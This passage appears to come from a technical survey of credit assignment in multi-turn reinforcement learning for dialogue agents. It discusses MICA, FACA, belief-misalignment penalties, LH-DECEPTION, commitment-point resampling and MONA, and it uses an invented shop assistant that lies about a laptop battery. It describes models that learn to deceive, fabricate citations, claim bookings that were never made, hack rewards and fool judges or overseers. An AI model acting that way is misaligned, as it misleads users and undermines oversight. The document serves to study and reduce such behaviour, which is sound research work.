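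Suppose a group contains two conversations, both starting at a distance of 10. In the first, a clumsy reply raises the distance to 11, and three good replies then lower it to 7, 4 and 2. In the second, a good first reply lowers the distance to 7, but it then stalls at 6. GRPO would give $+1$ to every turn of the first conversation, including the clumsy reply. Under MICA, the clumsy reply gets $+1$ for its return but about $-1.5$ for its immediate reward, an average of $-0.25$. The good reply that follows it gets about $+1.25$.

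Only the immediate part distinguishes the clumsy reply from its repair. If $\gamma$ were 1, the return from turn 1 would equal the starting distance minus the final distance. Both conversations start at the same distance, so comparing their returns would amount to comparing how they end, as GRPO does.

The researchers generated 727 scenarios and trained four Qwen models on them, sampling four conversations per scenario with a limit of 15 or 30 turns. A much larger Qwen model played the user and the judge. They tested the models on 30 unseen cases from EMPA, a benchmark in which Gemini 2.5 Pro plays both roles. The table gives EMPA scores, averaged over three random seeds except for the untrained models. REINFORCE++ here normalises immediate rewards across a whole training batch.

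| Model | Untrained | GRPO | REINFORCE++ | MICA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.7 | 28.2 | 50.3 | 58.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.3 | 33.7 | 36.9 | 41.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 53.5 | 56.8 | 62.8 | 68.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 68.9 | 73.6 | 78.3 | 84.2 |

The comparison between MICA and GRPO is unusually informative because both methods used the same judge, scenarios and number of conversations, and GRPO received the sum of the same turn rewards. Only the credit assignment differed, apart from MICA's discount and the extra weight it gives to immediate progress. A similar comparison could test whether better credit assignment teaches deception in dialogue, but it would have to measure honesty. Zhang and colleagues measured empathy and emotional skill.

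Combining immediate rewards and returns in the advantage worked better than using either alone. Qwen2.5-7B scored 58.2 with the mixture, 54.5 with returns alone, and 50.8 with immediate rewards alone. Moving all the weight from immediate rewards to returns also lengthened the average test conversation from 26.9 to 32.3 turns. When the researchers rewarded the remaining distance instead of its change, Qwen3-8B's score with immediate rewards alone fell from 38.5 to 18.2, because a reply's reward then depended mostly on what had happened before it.

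Replacing the training judge with either of two other models changed the average EMPA score by at most 2.7 points. But judges can agree that a statement is comforting without checking whether it is true. In a sample conversation, a user says she has finally learned to parallel park, and the model replies that it knew she could do it, though nothing in the conversation supported that claim. The phrase is harmless, and the judge gave the reply one point on each of the three needs, the same score it gave each of the next eight replies.

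### FACA: the next message as evidence

A customer-service agent may send several messages and use several tools before the user replies. *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (Zhao, Wen and colleagues, 2026) treats that reply as evidence about everything the agent has just done. Its method, Feedback-Aware Credit Assignment (FACA), combines this evidence with a check of the final result, such as whether the database contains the correct booking.

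The simulated user writes a message and a private label for what it is doing. The agent sees only the message. Confirming a proposal, supplying requested information or closing the conversation counts as $+1$. Asking for clarification, challenging a proposal or changing the goal counts as $-1$. A vague or invalid reaction counts as 0. FACA normalises these numbers across conversations that have reached the same turn number, and then calculates

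$$A_{k,q}=A_k^{\text{outcome}}+\lambda A_{k,q}^{\text{reaction}}$$

for turn $q$ of conversation $k$, with $\lambda=0.5$. A turn gets credit for the next reaction but not for later ones, while the outcome part is the ordinary GRPO advantage.

The next table applies this to the shop's four conversations. The customer objects to the heavy laptop in one and answers the good question in the other three. The MT-GRPO calculation assumes that the scorer gives the good question 1 and the heavy laptop 0, that there is no discount, and that the middle turns do not differ.

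| First turn and outcome | GRPO | MT-GRPO | FACA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy laptop, later repaired, sale | $+1.00$ | $-0.73$ | $+0.13$ |
| Good question, sale | $+1.00$ | $+1.58$ | $+1.29$ |
| Good question, no sale (two conversations) | $-1.00$ | $-0.42$ | $-0.71$ |

FACA removes most of the unearned credit for the heavy laptop, but the outcome still has more influence than the reaction.

Zhao and colleagues compared FACA with GRPO by training Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters on airline and retail tasks. Both methods used the same simulated user, starting models and training settings. Over three training runs, FACA raised average success across nine test domains from 34.7 to 40.6 per cent for the smaller model and from 42.5 to 52.7 per cent for the larger one.

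Most of the gain came from the telecom tasks, which were not part of the reinforcement learning. On one of the two telecom benchmarks, the larger model's success rate rose from 26.3 to 83.6 per cent. Some retail results got worse, and one fell from 52.2 to 43.8 per cent. Zhao and colleagues suggest that telecom users give more informative reactions because they change settings on their own phones and can report at once whether an instruction worked.

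The ablations, each a single run with the smaller model, indicate that both the content and the timing of the reactions matter. FACA averaged 39.4 per cent in this comparison, against 34.7 for outcome-only training. Attaching each reaction to a neighbouring turn lowered FACA's average to 33.9 per cent, randomising whether reactions counted as good or bad lowered it to 32.7, and reversing their sign lowered it to 15.1.

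### A pleased customer may be a misled one

Zhao and colleagues don't treat a user's reaction as proof that the model acted correctly, because a user may challenge a correct refusal, and rewarding the model when users supply information can encourage unnecessary questions. Lies are also hard to detect from reactions, because a customer who believes a lie reacts much like one who has heard good news.

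In the invented shop, the false claim about the battery reassures 80 per cent of customers, and the honest answer reassures 60 per cent. Count reassurance as $+1$ and doubt as $-1$. The average reaction is then $+0.6$ to the lie and $+0.2$ to the truth. When the assistant lies 10 per cent of the time, normalising over a large group and multiplying by $\lambda=0.5$ gives the lie an extra credit of

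$$0.5\times\frac{0.6-0.2}{0.97}\approx0.21$$

over the truth.

In the earlier case, where 30 per cent of customers ask for the inspection report, lying makes a sale 42 per cent of the time and honesty 50 per cent. The outcome part, normalised by a standard deviation of about 0.5, gives the lie 0.16 less credit than the truth. The total credit still favours lying by about 0.05, so training would teach the model to lie even though lying loses sales. With $\lambda$ below about 0.39, training would initially favour the truth.

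A second problem arises when the customer reads the report and objects. FACA attaches the objection to the turn in which the assistant handed over the report, not to the turn with the lie. An assistant that changes the subject instead of handing over the report gets a better reaction. In MICA, a loss of trust at turn 4 would still reduce the return at turn 1, with a weight of $0.95^3$, or about 86 per cent, but the immediate part of the credit would also penalize the disclosure.

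FACA's verified outcome can protect against some falsehoods. An agent that claims to have changed a booking may get a friendly reaction, but the database shows whether it did. The simulated user can't check, because it never sees the tool results. Williams and colleagues' chatbot learned from user ratings to claim false bookings in this situation.

But the outcome part, like any GRPO advantage, is zero when every conversation in a group succeeds or every one fails. This happened in 39 per cent of groups with the smaller model and 31 per cent with the larger. When every conversation in a group fails, a false "your booking is changed" that pleases the user would get positive reaction credit, with no outcome credit to offset it. Zhao and colleagues limit $\lambda$ partly to reduce such risks and acknowledge that this doesn't remove them. They also note that an earlier method, trained on real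 users' reactions, led to reward hacking when over-optimised.

During a repeat of the smaller model's training, the share of positive reactions rose from 70 per cent in the first third to 83 per cent in the last. Better service would explain this, but more agreeable messages could also have contributed, and the labels can't separate the two.

ITPO derives implicit turn rewards from the model's own probabilities. The earlier calculation, in which the rate of lying rose from 10 to about 23 per cent under a drift penalty of weight 0.1, shows how a reward can be recovered this way. Multiplying the logarithm of each answer's change in probability by 0.1 gives $+0.084$ for the lie and $-0.016$ for the truth. The difference is 0.1, which equals the gap between their sale rates. This method doesn't require feedback from a user or a judge at each turn, but the recovered reward favours the lie, as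 the original outcome did, because the lie leads to more sales.

### Higher scores, worse counselling

Reward hacking means raising the score without doing what the score was supposed to measure. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) studied it in clinical counselling and creative writing in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*. They trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model against a reward model fitted to human preferences. For the counselling task, those preferences came from clinical psychologists. They measured quality with separate benchmarks.

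In the main experiments, each training episode was a single reply. The reward model's score kept rising in both tasks, but the counselling benchmark score peaked at 3.69 and fell to 3.37 by the end, and the writing benchmark score fell from 58.9 to 54.8. The share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60 per cent, and nearly all the stories eventually included the word "galactic".

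Baldo and colleagues treat a rising reward score with falling benchmark results as a sign of reward hacking. They report that neither training over several turns with a simulated user nor retraining the reward model on the bad habits they had found prevented it. So taking later turns into account doesn't solve the problem when the reward itself favours the wrong replies.

Their own remedy, Dynalize, adds penalties during training. Every five steps, another language model reads 32 recent replies with their scores and looks for habits that the reward model seems to reward. It can then add a penalty, which a judge applies to later replies. With Dynalize, the final scores were 3.80 on the counselling benchmark and 60.5 on the writing benchmark. The researchers say the gains also held in multi-turn training.

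None of this measured deception. Neither starting a reply with "Okay" nor telling a story about a galactic empire gives the reader a false belief. Deception also doesn't require reward hacking. If the shop wants only sales and the score measures sales, an assistant that lies to make a sale is deceptive without hacking the reward. Some deception is also reward hacking, as when a chatbot earns a high rating by claiming a booking it never made. Penalties like these could help in such cases only if the falsehood is visible. The model that proposes the penalties needs evidence from at least two groups of replies, so it can detect a repeated phrase more easily than an occasional false claim about a battery.

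### Better at recovering, not at each step

We also can't tell from a rising success rate what a model has learned to do. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026), Zhu, Jin and colleagues compared models before and after multi-turn training, mostly with GRPO. The tasks involved programming, tool calls, database queries and FrozenLake, a game about crossing ice without falling through holes.

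The trained models did better when they had enough turns, but with a tight limit the advantage shrank and sometimes reversed. To find out why, the researchers had a 4-billion-parameter model write 16 possible next actions at the same points, before and after training. They scored the code by running tests and the game moves by calculating exact Q-values. The trained model's actions were better at only 46.8 per cent of the points in the programming task and 42.8 per cent in the game.

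After a deliberately inserted mistake, the trained model did better at 67.3 and 65.7 per cent of the points. It went on to finish the programming task 38.5 per cent of the time, compared with 22.9 per cent for the original model. During training on that task, the reward for whole attempts rose by 0.331 while the average quality of single steps fell by 0.097.

GRPO's shared credit could produce this pattern, because it reinforces the mistake along with the repair whenever an attempt succeeds. In the game, finer credit helped: both exact Q-values and a method that compares actions at recurring states made performance steadier under tight limits. But finer credit doesn't reliably fix the problem, since PPO and the same state-comparison method did no better than GRPO under tight limits in the tool-calling task.

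In dialogue, the skill of recovering might include inventing a second falsehood when a customer doubts the first. This is conjecture, because Zhu and colleagues did not include dialogue tasks.

Another of their results is relevant to deception that combines several ordinary steps. On computer terminal tasks, most of the trained model's individual actions were about as likely under the original model as the original model's own actions. But the trained model gave its own successful attempts, taken as whole sequences, far higher probability than the original model did. Some of that gap is automatic, since on average any model gives its own output a higher probability than another model does. Still, multi-turn training may work largely by combining familiar steps in new ways. Sound advice at turn 1 and a lie at turn 4 could each be a message the original model might have written, so a check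 for unusual replies might miss the combination.

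## Penalising false beliefs over a whole dialogue

The training methods described so far rewarded sales, ratings, solved tasks or signs of comfort. A user's false belief affected those rewards only indirectly, for example when a misled customer returned a laptop. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL*, measured false beliefs directly and trained a model to leave users with fewer of them.

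### Belief misalignment

Each of their tasks has a short list of possible facts, such as whether a house has a garage. The speaker knows which are true and the listener doesn't. Before the first message, and again after each of the speaker's messages, a language model guesses what the listener believes. Let $\phi$ be the facts, written as zeros and ones, and $b_t$ the guessed beliefs after message $t$. Belief misalignment over $n$ messages is

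$$M=\frac{d_n-d_0}{n},\qquad d_t=\lVert\phi-b_t\rVert_1$$

With yes-or-no beliefs, the distance $d_t$ is the number of facts the listener has wrong. If a customer starts with one false belief and has three after four messages, the score is $+0.5$. A negative score means the listener ended up closer to the truth.

Abdulhai and colleagues compared this measure with four others. Twenty annotators rated how deceptive the speaker was, from 1 to 5, in 60 dialogues.

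| Metric | What it measures | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Deception count | Share of messages that a judge model calls deceptive | 0.672 |
| Deception rating | Average deceptiveness of the messages, from 1 to 5 | 0.584 |
| Falsehood count | Share of messages that contain false information | 0.609 |
| Deceptive regret | Average size of the change in the listener's beliefs | 0.738 |
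| Belief misalignment | Change in the distance from the facts, per message | 0.788 |

With 60 independent dialogues, a correlation of 0.788 has a 95 per cent interval of roughly 0.67 to 0.87, so the study is too small to establish that belief misalignment correlates with human judgment better than deceptive regret does. But regret is flawed because it ignores whether the listener's beliefs become more or less accurate. In one sample dialogue, where a seller honestly corrects a buyer's mistakes about a house, regret is 2, near the top of its usual range, while belief misalignment is $-0.67$.

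The metrics that judge single messages have trouble with literal truths that mislead. In a sample dialogue about a laptop, the user wants a touchscreen, and the agent praises the "vibrant, responsive panel". The laptop has no touchscreen, is heavy and has poor battery life. The judge finds no deceptive message, yet the user ends up wrong on all three points. (The published misalignment score of 0.6 is the share of the user's five final beliefs that are false. With seven messages from the agent, the formula could give at most 3/7, or 0.43.)

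A measure of change can miss an existing false belief that a speaker leaves alone. In a sample dialogue about a charity, the donor falsely believes from the start that the charity has already helped 100 children, and the charity worker never mentions it. Abdulhai and colleagues present the dialogue's positive score as evidence that the metric detects this omission, but a belief that was false throughout adds nothing to $d_n-d_0$. The score came from two other beliefs that had changed by the last measurement. Training on the metric would still favour correcting the donor, because a correction would lower the score.

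### Four tasks and a rescaled score

In the house-showing task, a seller tries to persuade a buyer to visit a house with five possible features. In the nutrition task, an adviser discusses five ways to gain energy with a reluctant patient. In the charity task, a worker asks for up to \$2 from someone who doesn't know that only 65 per cent of donations reach children. The last task is the game of books, hats and balls in which Lewis and colleagues had found feigned interest. Neither player knows what each item is worth to the other. Language models play both sides in dialogues of up to ten turns.

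A published score of 0 doesn't mean that the listener ended the dialogue as well informed as before. Raw scores for house showing usually run from $-1$ to 0.5, and the researchers rescale them to between 0 and 1 without giving the formula. If $-1$ becomes 0 and 0.5 becomes 1, a seller who leaves the buyer as well informed as before scores 0.67. If the rescaling uses the metric's theoretical limits, which are symmetric around zero, that seller scores 0.5. A seller who scores 0.4 may well have improved the buyer's knowledge. The abstract's claim that models deceive in about 26 per cent of turns doesn't depend on this scale, since it matches the average deception count over the four tasks.

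Instructions to lie or be honest had the opposite of their expected effects on the score. When Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct played the house seller, it scored 0.68 with neither instruction, 0.47 when told to lie about the house, and 0.75 when told to be honest. Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that a model asked for honesty may overcompensate with disclaimers. It is also possible that the guessed beliefs don't follow the seller's statements closely enough, which would be a serious problem for a score used as a training reward.

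### Training the house seller

The researchers trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on the house-showing task only, using 9,700 dialogue pairs for training and 2,400 for testing. They first trained the model to imitate the dialogues, then trained it further with KTO, PPO or REINFORCE, a simpler policy-gradient method without a critic. The program computed the reward after each conversation ended.

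| Model or training method | Task reward | Belief misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Instruction-tuned version | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Imitation | 0.52 | 0.37 |
| Imitation of filtered dialogues | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| KTO for task reward | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| KTO against misalignment | 0.39 | 0.28 |
| KTO for both aims | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| REINFORCE against misalignment | 0.41 | 0.20 |
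| PPO against misalignment | 0.40 | 0.11 |

The headline result is that PPO reduced the deception score by 77.6 per cent, from 0.49 to 0.11, though because of the rescaling this doesn't mean 77.6 per cent fewer deceptions. On either reading of the scale, buyers who talked to the instruction-tuned model ended up, on average, no further from the truth than they began, and after PPO they ended up much closer to it. Using the instruction-tuned model as the baseline also makes PPO's effect look larger, because PPO started from an imitation-trained model that scored 0.37. The main text names Llama-3.1-8B as the starting model, while the appendix names Meta-Llama-3-8B-Instruct, so it isn't certain which row shows the model before any training.

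Abdulhai and colleagues say that PPO did this without significantly reducing task performance, but the task reward fell by about a quarter, from 0.53 to 0.40. Penalising false beliefs may not have caused the drop, because all five models trained with KTO, REINFORCE or PPO scored between 0.39 and 0.41, including the one trained only to raise the task reward. Imitating filtered dialogues kept the reward at 0.52 and lowered misalignment to 0.25, which looks like the best compromise in the table.

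Training with KTO on task reward alone barely changed the seller's deception score, which was 0.44 against 0.42 for the original model. But it also failed to raise the task reward, so we can't conclude from this run whether learning to sell makes a model more deceptive. A PPO run on task reward alone would have been the natural test, but neither the main text nor the appendix reports one.

*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) describes a similar run in a different setting, training Qwen3 models to persuade with the change in the receiver's belief as the only reward. This reward resembles deceptive regret turned into a goal, because a change counts whether or not it brings the receiver closer to the truth. The models found effective shortcuts that the researchers class as misaligned. Direct penalties reduced both distortion and coercion, but reduced coercion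 more. The results support the idea that rewarding only persuasive success can teach bad tactics, but the study compares rewards, not ways of assigning credit.

The house-seller results don't show whether finer credit makes honesty easier to learn either. The misalignment scores of 0.28 for KTO, 0.20 for REINFORCE and 0.11 for PPO are consistent with the earlier calculation, which assumed a judge who catches half of all lies, but the three methods differ in more than how they assign credit, and each has its own best settings. Without repeated training runs, we also can't tell how much the scores vary by chance. A proper test would keep PPO and its data fixed, vary only how it distributes the reward, and run each version with and without the penalty.

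The researchers also tested the trained models with the same metric they had used as the reward. They report no human ratings of the dialogues after training, and no scores on the other four metrics. Stating the facts plainly is the most obvious way to lower misalignment, so the improvement may well be real. But a model could learn wording that shifts the guessed beliefs more than it would shift a real person's beliefs.

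### Dividing the penalty among turns

The distance at the end minus the distance at the start equals the sum of the changes along the way, because the intermediate terms cancel:

$$d_n-d_0=\sum_{t=1}^{n}(d_t-d_{t-1})$$

Abdulhai and colleagues give this identity in their appendix but prefer the version on the left because it needs only two distances. The version on the right lets a developer penalise each turn for the change it causes. With a penalty weight $c$, turn $t$ gets $-c\,(d_t-d_{t-1})$, and the penalties from that turn onward sum to $-c\,(d_n-d_{t-1})$. Since $d_{t-1}$ depends only on the dialogue before turn $t$, subtracting it works like a baseline. If there is no discount and credit from later turns counts in full, dividing the penalty across turns therefore leaves the average update unchanged and removes the noise from earlier changes in belief. MICA's turn rewards use the same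 cancellation for a user's emotional needs. Replacing those needs with a list of facts would allow a direct test of turn-level credit for honesty.

Because the original score divides by $n$, each new false belief adds 1/3 to the penalty in a conversation with three messages from the seller, but only 1/10 in a conversation with ten. A deceptive seller can therefore reduce the penalty by talking for longer, while an honest one scores best by correcting the buyer quickly and stopping. The paper doesn't report how long the conversations were after training, so shorter conversations may account for some of PPO's low score. A fixed weight per false belief would remove these incentives.

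A score based only on the final beliefs also ignores a lie that the speaker corrects before the dialogue ends. If the shop's assistant calls the battery new at turn 1, takes the payment at turn 2 and admits the truth at turn 3, then $d_3=d_0$ and there is no penalty. Penalising the change in false belief at each turn doesn't help without a discount, because the correction cancels the earlier penalty. With a discount of 0.95 per turn, the total penalty is $1-0.95^2$, or about a tenth of the penalty for a false belief that is never corrected. Ignoring corrected lies matters less in house showing, where the buyer decides at the end.

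Dividing the penalty also makes training depend on every intermediate guess about the listener's beliefs, and these guesses can be mistaken. In a sample dialogue from the nutrition task, the adviser's first reply says, correctly for this scenario, that protein gives energy. The next guess assigns the patient false beliefs about carbohydrates, hydration and exercise, none of which the adviser has mentioned, so the distance rises from 0 to 3. This guess matches the patient's stated preferences, so the model may have confused those preferences with beliefs. The adviser's fourth reply contains the hedged statement about carbohydrates that Abdulhai and colleagues consider misleading, but the distance does not change because the guess had already attributed that belief to the patient.

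A per-turn penalty would penalise the accurate first reply for three false beliefs and leave the misleading reply unpenalised. When the program adds up the whole dialogue, most of these errors cancel, and the score is a moderate 0.33. The errors would remain if credit were assigned by looking only one turn ahead.

### A turn that changes no tracked belief

Suppose the shop tracks one belief, that the battery is new, and the customer starts undecided, with a belief of 0.5. The battery is old, so the distance from the truth is also 0.5. At turn 1 the assistant honestly advises against an overpriced case, which makes the customer trust the assistant. At turn 2 the assistant says the battery is new, and the trusting customer's belief rises to 0.9.

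| Turn | The assistant's message | Distance afterwards | Change at this turn | Change from this turn to the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Honest advice about the case | 0.5 | 0 | $+0.4$ |
| 2 | False claim about the battery | 0.9 | $+0.4$ | $+0.4$ |
| 3 | Closing the sale | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

The advice changes no tracked belief, so it gets no immediate penalty. Suppose that without the advice, the customer would have been more sceptical and the same lie would have raised their belief only to 0.6. The advice then adds 0.3 to the final distance, and turn 1 can be penalised for this only through credit from later turns.

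Whether trust-building deserves a penalty depends on what the assistant does next. If it gives the battery's true age instead, let the trusting customer's belief fall to 0.1 and the sceptical customer's only to 0.4. When the assistant lies with probability $p$ at turn 2, the advice changes the expected final distance by

$$0.3\,p-0.3\,(1-p)=0.3\,(2p-1)$$

At $p=0.9$ this is $+0.24$, so the penalty discourages the advice. At $p=0.1$ it is $-0.24$, so the penalty term rewards the advice because it helps the customer believe the truth. Accurate credit from later turns would therefore discourage trust-building while the assistant mostly lies and encourage it once the assistant is mostly honest.

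An immediate penalty could still stop the lie, since the claim at turn 2 changes the tracked belief at once. The danger arises if every turn gets credit for the sale but only the turn where a belief changes is penalised. The advice is then rewarded for a sale that the later lie helped produce, without being penalised for the lie. FACA splits its reward in a similar way, spreading the outcome over the whole conversation but attaching each user reaction to a single turn.

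The developer could add "this seller is reliable" to the tracked beliefs, but at turn 1 its truth depends on what the seller will do later. Other lies, such as the one about another customer coming for the laptop, go unpenalised because the tracked beliefs don't cover the relevant fact.

### Reading the whole history

A judge can look for deception in the complete record instead of tracking a fixed list of facts. *LH-DECEPTION* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does this for a simulated consulting project. One language model, the performer, works through 14 connected tasks for a startup, from market research to a launch plan. GPT-5-mini supervises it, gives feedback and allows up to three attempts per task. About half the tasks include an event that puts the performer under pressure, such as investors threatening to withdraw funding. After the project ends, GPT-5 audits every round with access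 to the full history.

The auditor reviewed 20 projects for each of 11 models from 2024 and 2025. The share of rounds in which it found deception ranged from 21.4 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4 to 79.3 per cent for DeepSeek V3-0324. Fabrication was the most common form. For four of the models, Xu and colleagues also ran an auditor that saw only the single step after each event.

| Model | Single step | Whole history | Difference in percentage points |
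|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20.2% | 24.8% | 4.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 31.1% | 33.5% | 2.4 |
| GPT-4o | 51.1% | 63.7% | 12.6 |
| DeepSeek V3-0324 | 70.5% | 79.3% | 8.8 |

The average difference is 7.1 points. Xu and colleagues take this as evidence that some deception becomes visible only over a long history. They also write in the main text that up to 12.6 per cent of the additional cases involved subtle omissions or delayed misrepresentations, but in the detailed results 12.6 is the gap for GPT-4o. Most of the deception was already visible in a single step. The two smaller gaps are within sampling error if the two audits are independent, and nobody checked whether people agreed with the extra detections specifically.

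The human checks of the auditor were encouraging but small. An expert spent three hours on one project and disagreed with 1 of the auditor's 16 judgments. In that case, the performer had proposed a threshold that wasn't in its source file, which the auditor called fabrication and the expert considered an ordinary suggestion. Three annotators then labelled 155 rounds from ten projects, and their agreement with the auditor gave a Cohen's kappa of 0.732, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

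Deception is hard to separate from poor work here. The auditor's instructions require a plausible intent to mislead, but the auditor sees only the performer's messages and must infer intent from the situation. In an example of what the paper calls a chain of deception, Qwen3-235B cites files from an earlier round without saying so. In the next round, it attributes 33 per cent of lost customers to one cause and cites a file that doesn't contain the figure. The false citation could be a lie or an ordinary hallucination. Models that needed more rounds also had higher deception rates, with a correlation of 0.72, and Xu and colleagues suggest that the extra rounds often reflect weaker ability.

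Xu and colleagues didn't train on these labels, but the labels could serve as turn-level penalties. If a contradiction in round 9 revealed that a statement in round 3 was false, the auditor could mark round 3 directly, without needing a critic to trace the blame back. This would help with early lies that come out later, but it wouldn't penalise honest advice that makes a later lie believable, because the advice itself isn't deceptive.

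### Finding the point of commitment

Resampling can show whether an early step makes a later lie more likely. Merrill and Srivastava (2026), in *The Point of No Return*, apply it to the reasoning a model writes before its answer. They keep the reasoning up to a given sentence, generate 50 continuations, and measure the fraction that end in deception. If a deceptive ending counts as a reward of 1, this fraction estimates the value of the prefix from sampled continuations, as REFUEL does for conversations. The change in value when the next sentence is added is that sentence's one-step credit for deception.

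The five settings are a card game with bluffing, directions through a maze, investment advice, used-car sales and a job negotiation. Nobody tells the model to deceive, but it benefits from doing so. A program stores the true situation, such as the cards or the competing job offer, so the labels don't depend on a judge's impression of the model's honesty.

Merrill and Srivastava call a sentence a commitment point if it raises the deception rate by more than 0.3, which is about three standard errors with 50 continuations. Among deceptive answers from four reasoning models, the share with a commitment point ranged from 16.0 per cent for GPT-OSS-20B to 58.2 per cent for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. On average, the first commitment point came between 57 and 67 per cent of the way through the reasoning. For three of the four models, most deceptive answers had no commitment point. In those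 cases, the rate may have risen gradually or been high from the start.

People could often recognise the sentences the method found. In a test with 100 examples, the majority of readers expected deception in 26.1 per cent of cases when the text stopped just before the commitment sentence, and in 78.7 per cent when it included that sentence. In another test, readers who thought there was a clear decision nearly always chose the same sentence as the method, but in 34.2 per cent of responses readers said no decision was clear yet.

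Even labels made without an AI judge have limits. In the maze, any recommended move that isn't on a shortest path counts as deceptive, so the labels don't distinguish a confused guide from a dishonest one. The researchers also kept only situations in which the model sometimes deceived and sometimes didn't, so the results provide little evidence about situations where it always lies.

The experiment examines a single piece of reasoning and doesn't measure effects across dialogue turns. A developer could extend it by keeping a conversation up to a given turn and continuing it 50 times with a simulated customer. But counting lies could still miss the effect of the honest advice about the overpriced case. If the assistant lies about the battery 80 per cent of the time whether or not it has given that advice, the deception rate is the same in both cases. The customer's expected distance from the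 truth at the end, however, is $0.8\times0.9+0.2\times0.1=0.74$ with the advice and $0.8\times0.6+0.2\times0.4=0.56$ without it. Measuring the customer's final beliefs in the same continuations would reveal that difference, provided that good advice raises the simulated customer's trust as much as it would a real customer's.

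## MONA: keeping later rewards from earlier turns

A penalty for false beliefs depends on a judge who can detect them. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) considers what a developer can do when nobody can reliably tell that a model has misbehaved. Its method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), trains each step on the reward from that step plus an overseer's forecast of how useful the step will be later. The overseer, who may be a person or another model, makes the forecast without seeing what follows. If a conversation ends in a sale, the sale therefore doesn't add to the reward for the opening message.

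MONA targets multi-step reward hacking, where an undesired strategy earns a high reward through two or more steps, all of them necessary and none sufficient alone. For example, if the invented shop wants honest sales but rewards every sale, the model could make a false claim about the battery at turn 1 and then make the sale at turn 2. Farquhar and colleagues think single steps are easier to evaluate than long plans, partly because an early step can undermine the evaluation of a later one.

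### A forecast in place of a value

At each prefix, ordinary reinforcement learning favours the message with the highest

$$r(s_t,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb E\big[V(s_{t+1})\big]$$

MONA favours the message with the highest

$$r^I(s_t,a)+r^A(s_t,a)$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's approval. In practice, the program splits each finished conversation into episodes of one turn, adds the approval to each turn's reward, and runs an ordinary policy-gradient update.

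The overseer's approval replaces the value of the next prefix as the estimate of how promising the conversation now looks. A critic learns that estimate from how conversations ended, including sales won by lying, whereas the overseer bases it on their own understanding of what makes a message useful.

Without the overseer's approval, MONA would amount to a discount factor of zero. In the earlier calculation, a discount factor below about 0.67 per turn removed the incentive to make a false claim, but it also removed the incentive to ask a clarifying question with the same loss and later gain in reward. An overseer can treat the two differently, because people can see why a question is useful before they hear the answer.

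### What the theorem rules out

Farquhar and colleagues analyse the method with a causal influence diagram, a graph whose arrows show which quantities affect which. An agent has a control incentive on a quantity if it could score higher by controlling that quantity. In the diagram, this requires a path of arrows from the agent's decision, through the quantity, to something that counts towards the agent's score.

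They prove that an agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning has a control incentive on every later state and reward, while a MONA agent has one only on the immediate result of its action, on the immediate reward and on the approval. The proof involves following the arrows from an action to its score. In the shop, the claim at turn 1 affects what the customer believes, and that belief affects the sale at turn 2. Under ordinary training, the sale counts towards the score for turn 1, so the path is complete. Under MONA, the claim can still cause the sale, but the sale doesn't count towards the score for turn 1, so the path stops at the sale.

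Even when the theorem holds, the agent has an incentive to influence the overseer, because a message that makes the overseer wrongly expect good results still earns approval. The theorem also requires that later events not affect the approval, so the overseer must not see them.

### A misleading first turn

In a two-turn version of the shop, the assistant answers the question about the battery at turn 1, and the customer buys or leaves at turn 2. As before, the false claim leads to a sale 60 per cent of the time and the honest answer 50 per cent. A judge reads the first message and gives it 0 if it detects a lie and 0.1 otherwise. The judge detects the lie with probability $c$.

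Under ordinary training, the false claim earns $0.1(1-c)+0.6$ on average and the honest answer earns $0.1+0.5$. Under MONA, turn 1 gets only the judge's part of the reward.

| Share of lies the judge catches | Lie's gain over honesty, ordinary training | Lie's gain over honesty, MONA |
|---|---|---|
| None | $+0.10$ | 0 |
| 30% | $+0.07$ | $-0.03$ |
| All | 0 | $-0.10$ |

With ordinary training, lying scores higher than honesty unless the judge catches every lie. If the judge's score had the same weight as a sale, catching 10 per cent of lies would be enough to remove that advantage. With MONA, lying scores worse than honesty if the judge catches any lies, because the reward from a later sale no longer makes up for the ones it catches. Even if the judge catches none, training does not favour lying. In an earlier example, the judge caught one phrasing of a lie more often than another, so the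 second phrasing became more common. With MONA, both phrasings would score below the honest answer.

This works only if the judge doesn't prefer the lie for some other reason. "The battery is new" sounds like better news than "it's two years old", and a judge who can't check which is true might rate it as more helpful. The lie would then earn a reward immediately, and MONA would reinforce it.

MONA also doesn't stop the assistant from learning to lie in the last turn, because the sale is that turn's immediate reward. If the assistant closes the sale at turn 2 by falsely saying that another customer is coming for the laptop this afternoon, the lie gets full credit.

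In the earlier example, friendly advice at turn 1 made a later lie more effective. MONA stops the lie from adding credit to the advice, but an overseer will probably approve of the advice anyway because it is good, so it still becomes common. The lie at turn 2 then makes trusting customers more likely to buy, which raises the immediate reward. The assistant could therefore end up making the same two moves as under ordinary training.

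### Writing the tests, then the code

In the main experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, solved short programming problems in two steps. It first wrote ten tests, each giving an input and the correct output. It then received the problem and its own tests, and wrote code to pass the tests. The model could make the second step easier by writing trivial tests.

A fixed copy of Gemini 1.5 Flash judged whether each test was valid and whether it was correct. A test scored 1 if it was both, 0.3 if it was only one of them, and 0 otherwise. The judge did not assess whether the tests together covered the problem. The reward for the code was the share of the model's own tests that it passed, minus a penalty for length. The average test score counted for a tenth as much as this reward. The problems came from a cleaned and extended version of an existing collection, with 649 for training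 and 500 for evaluation.

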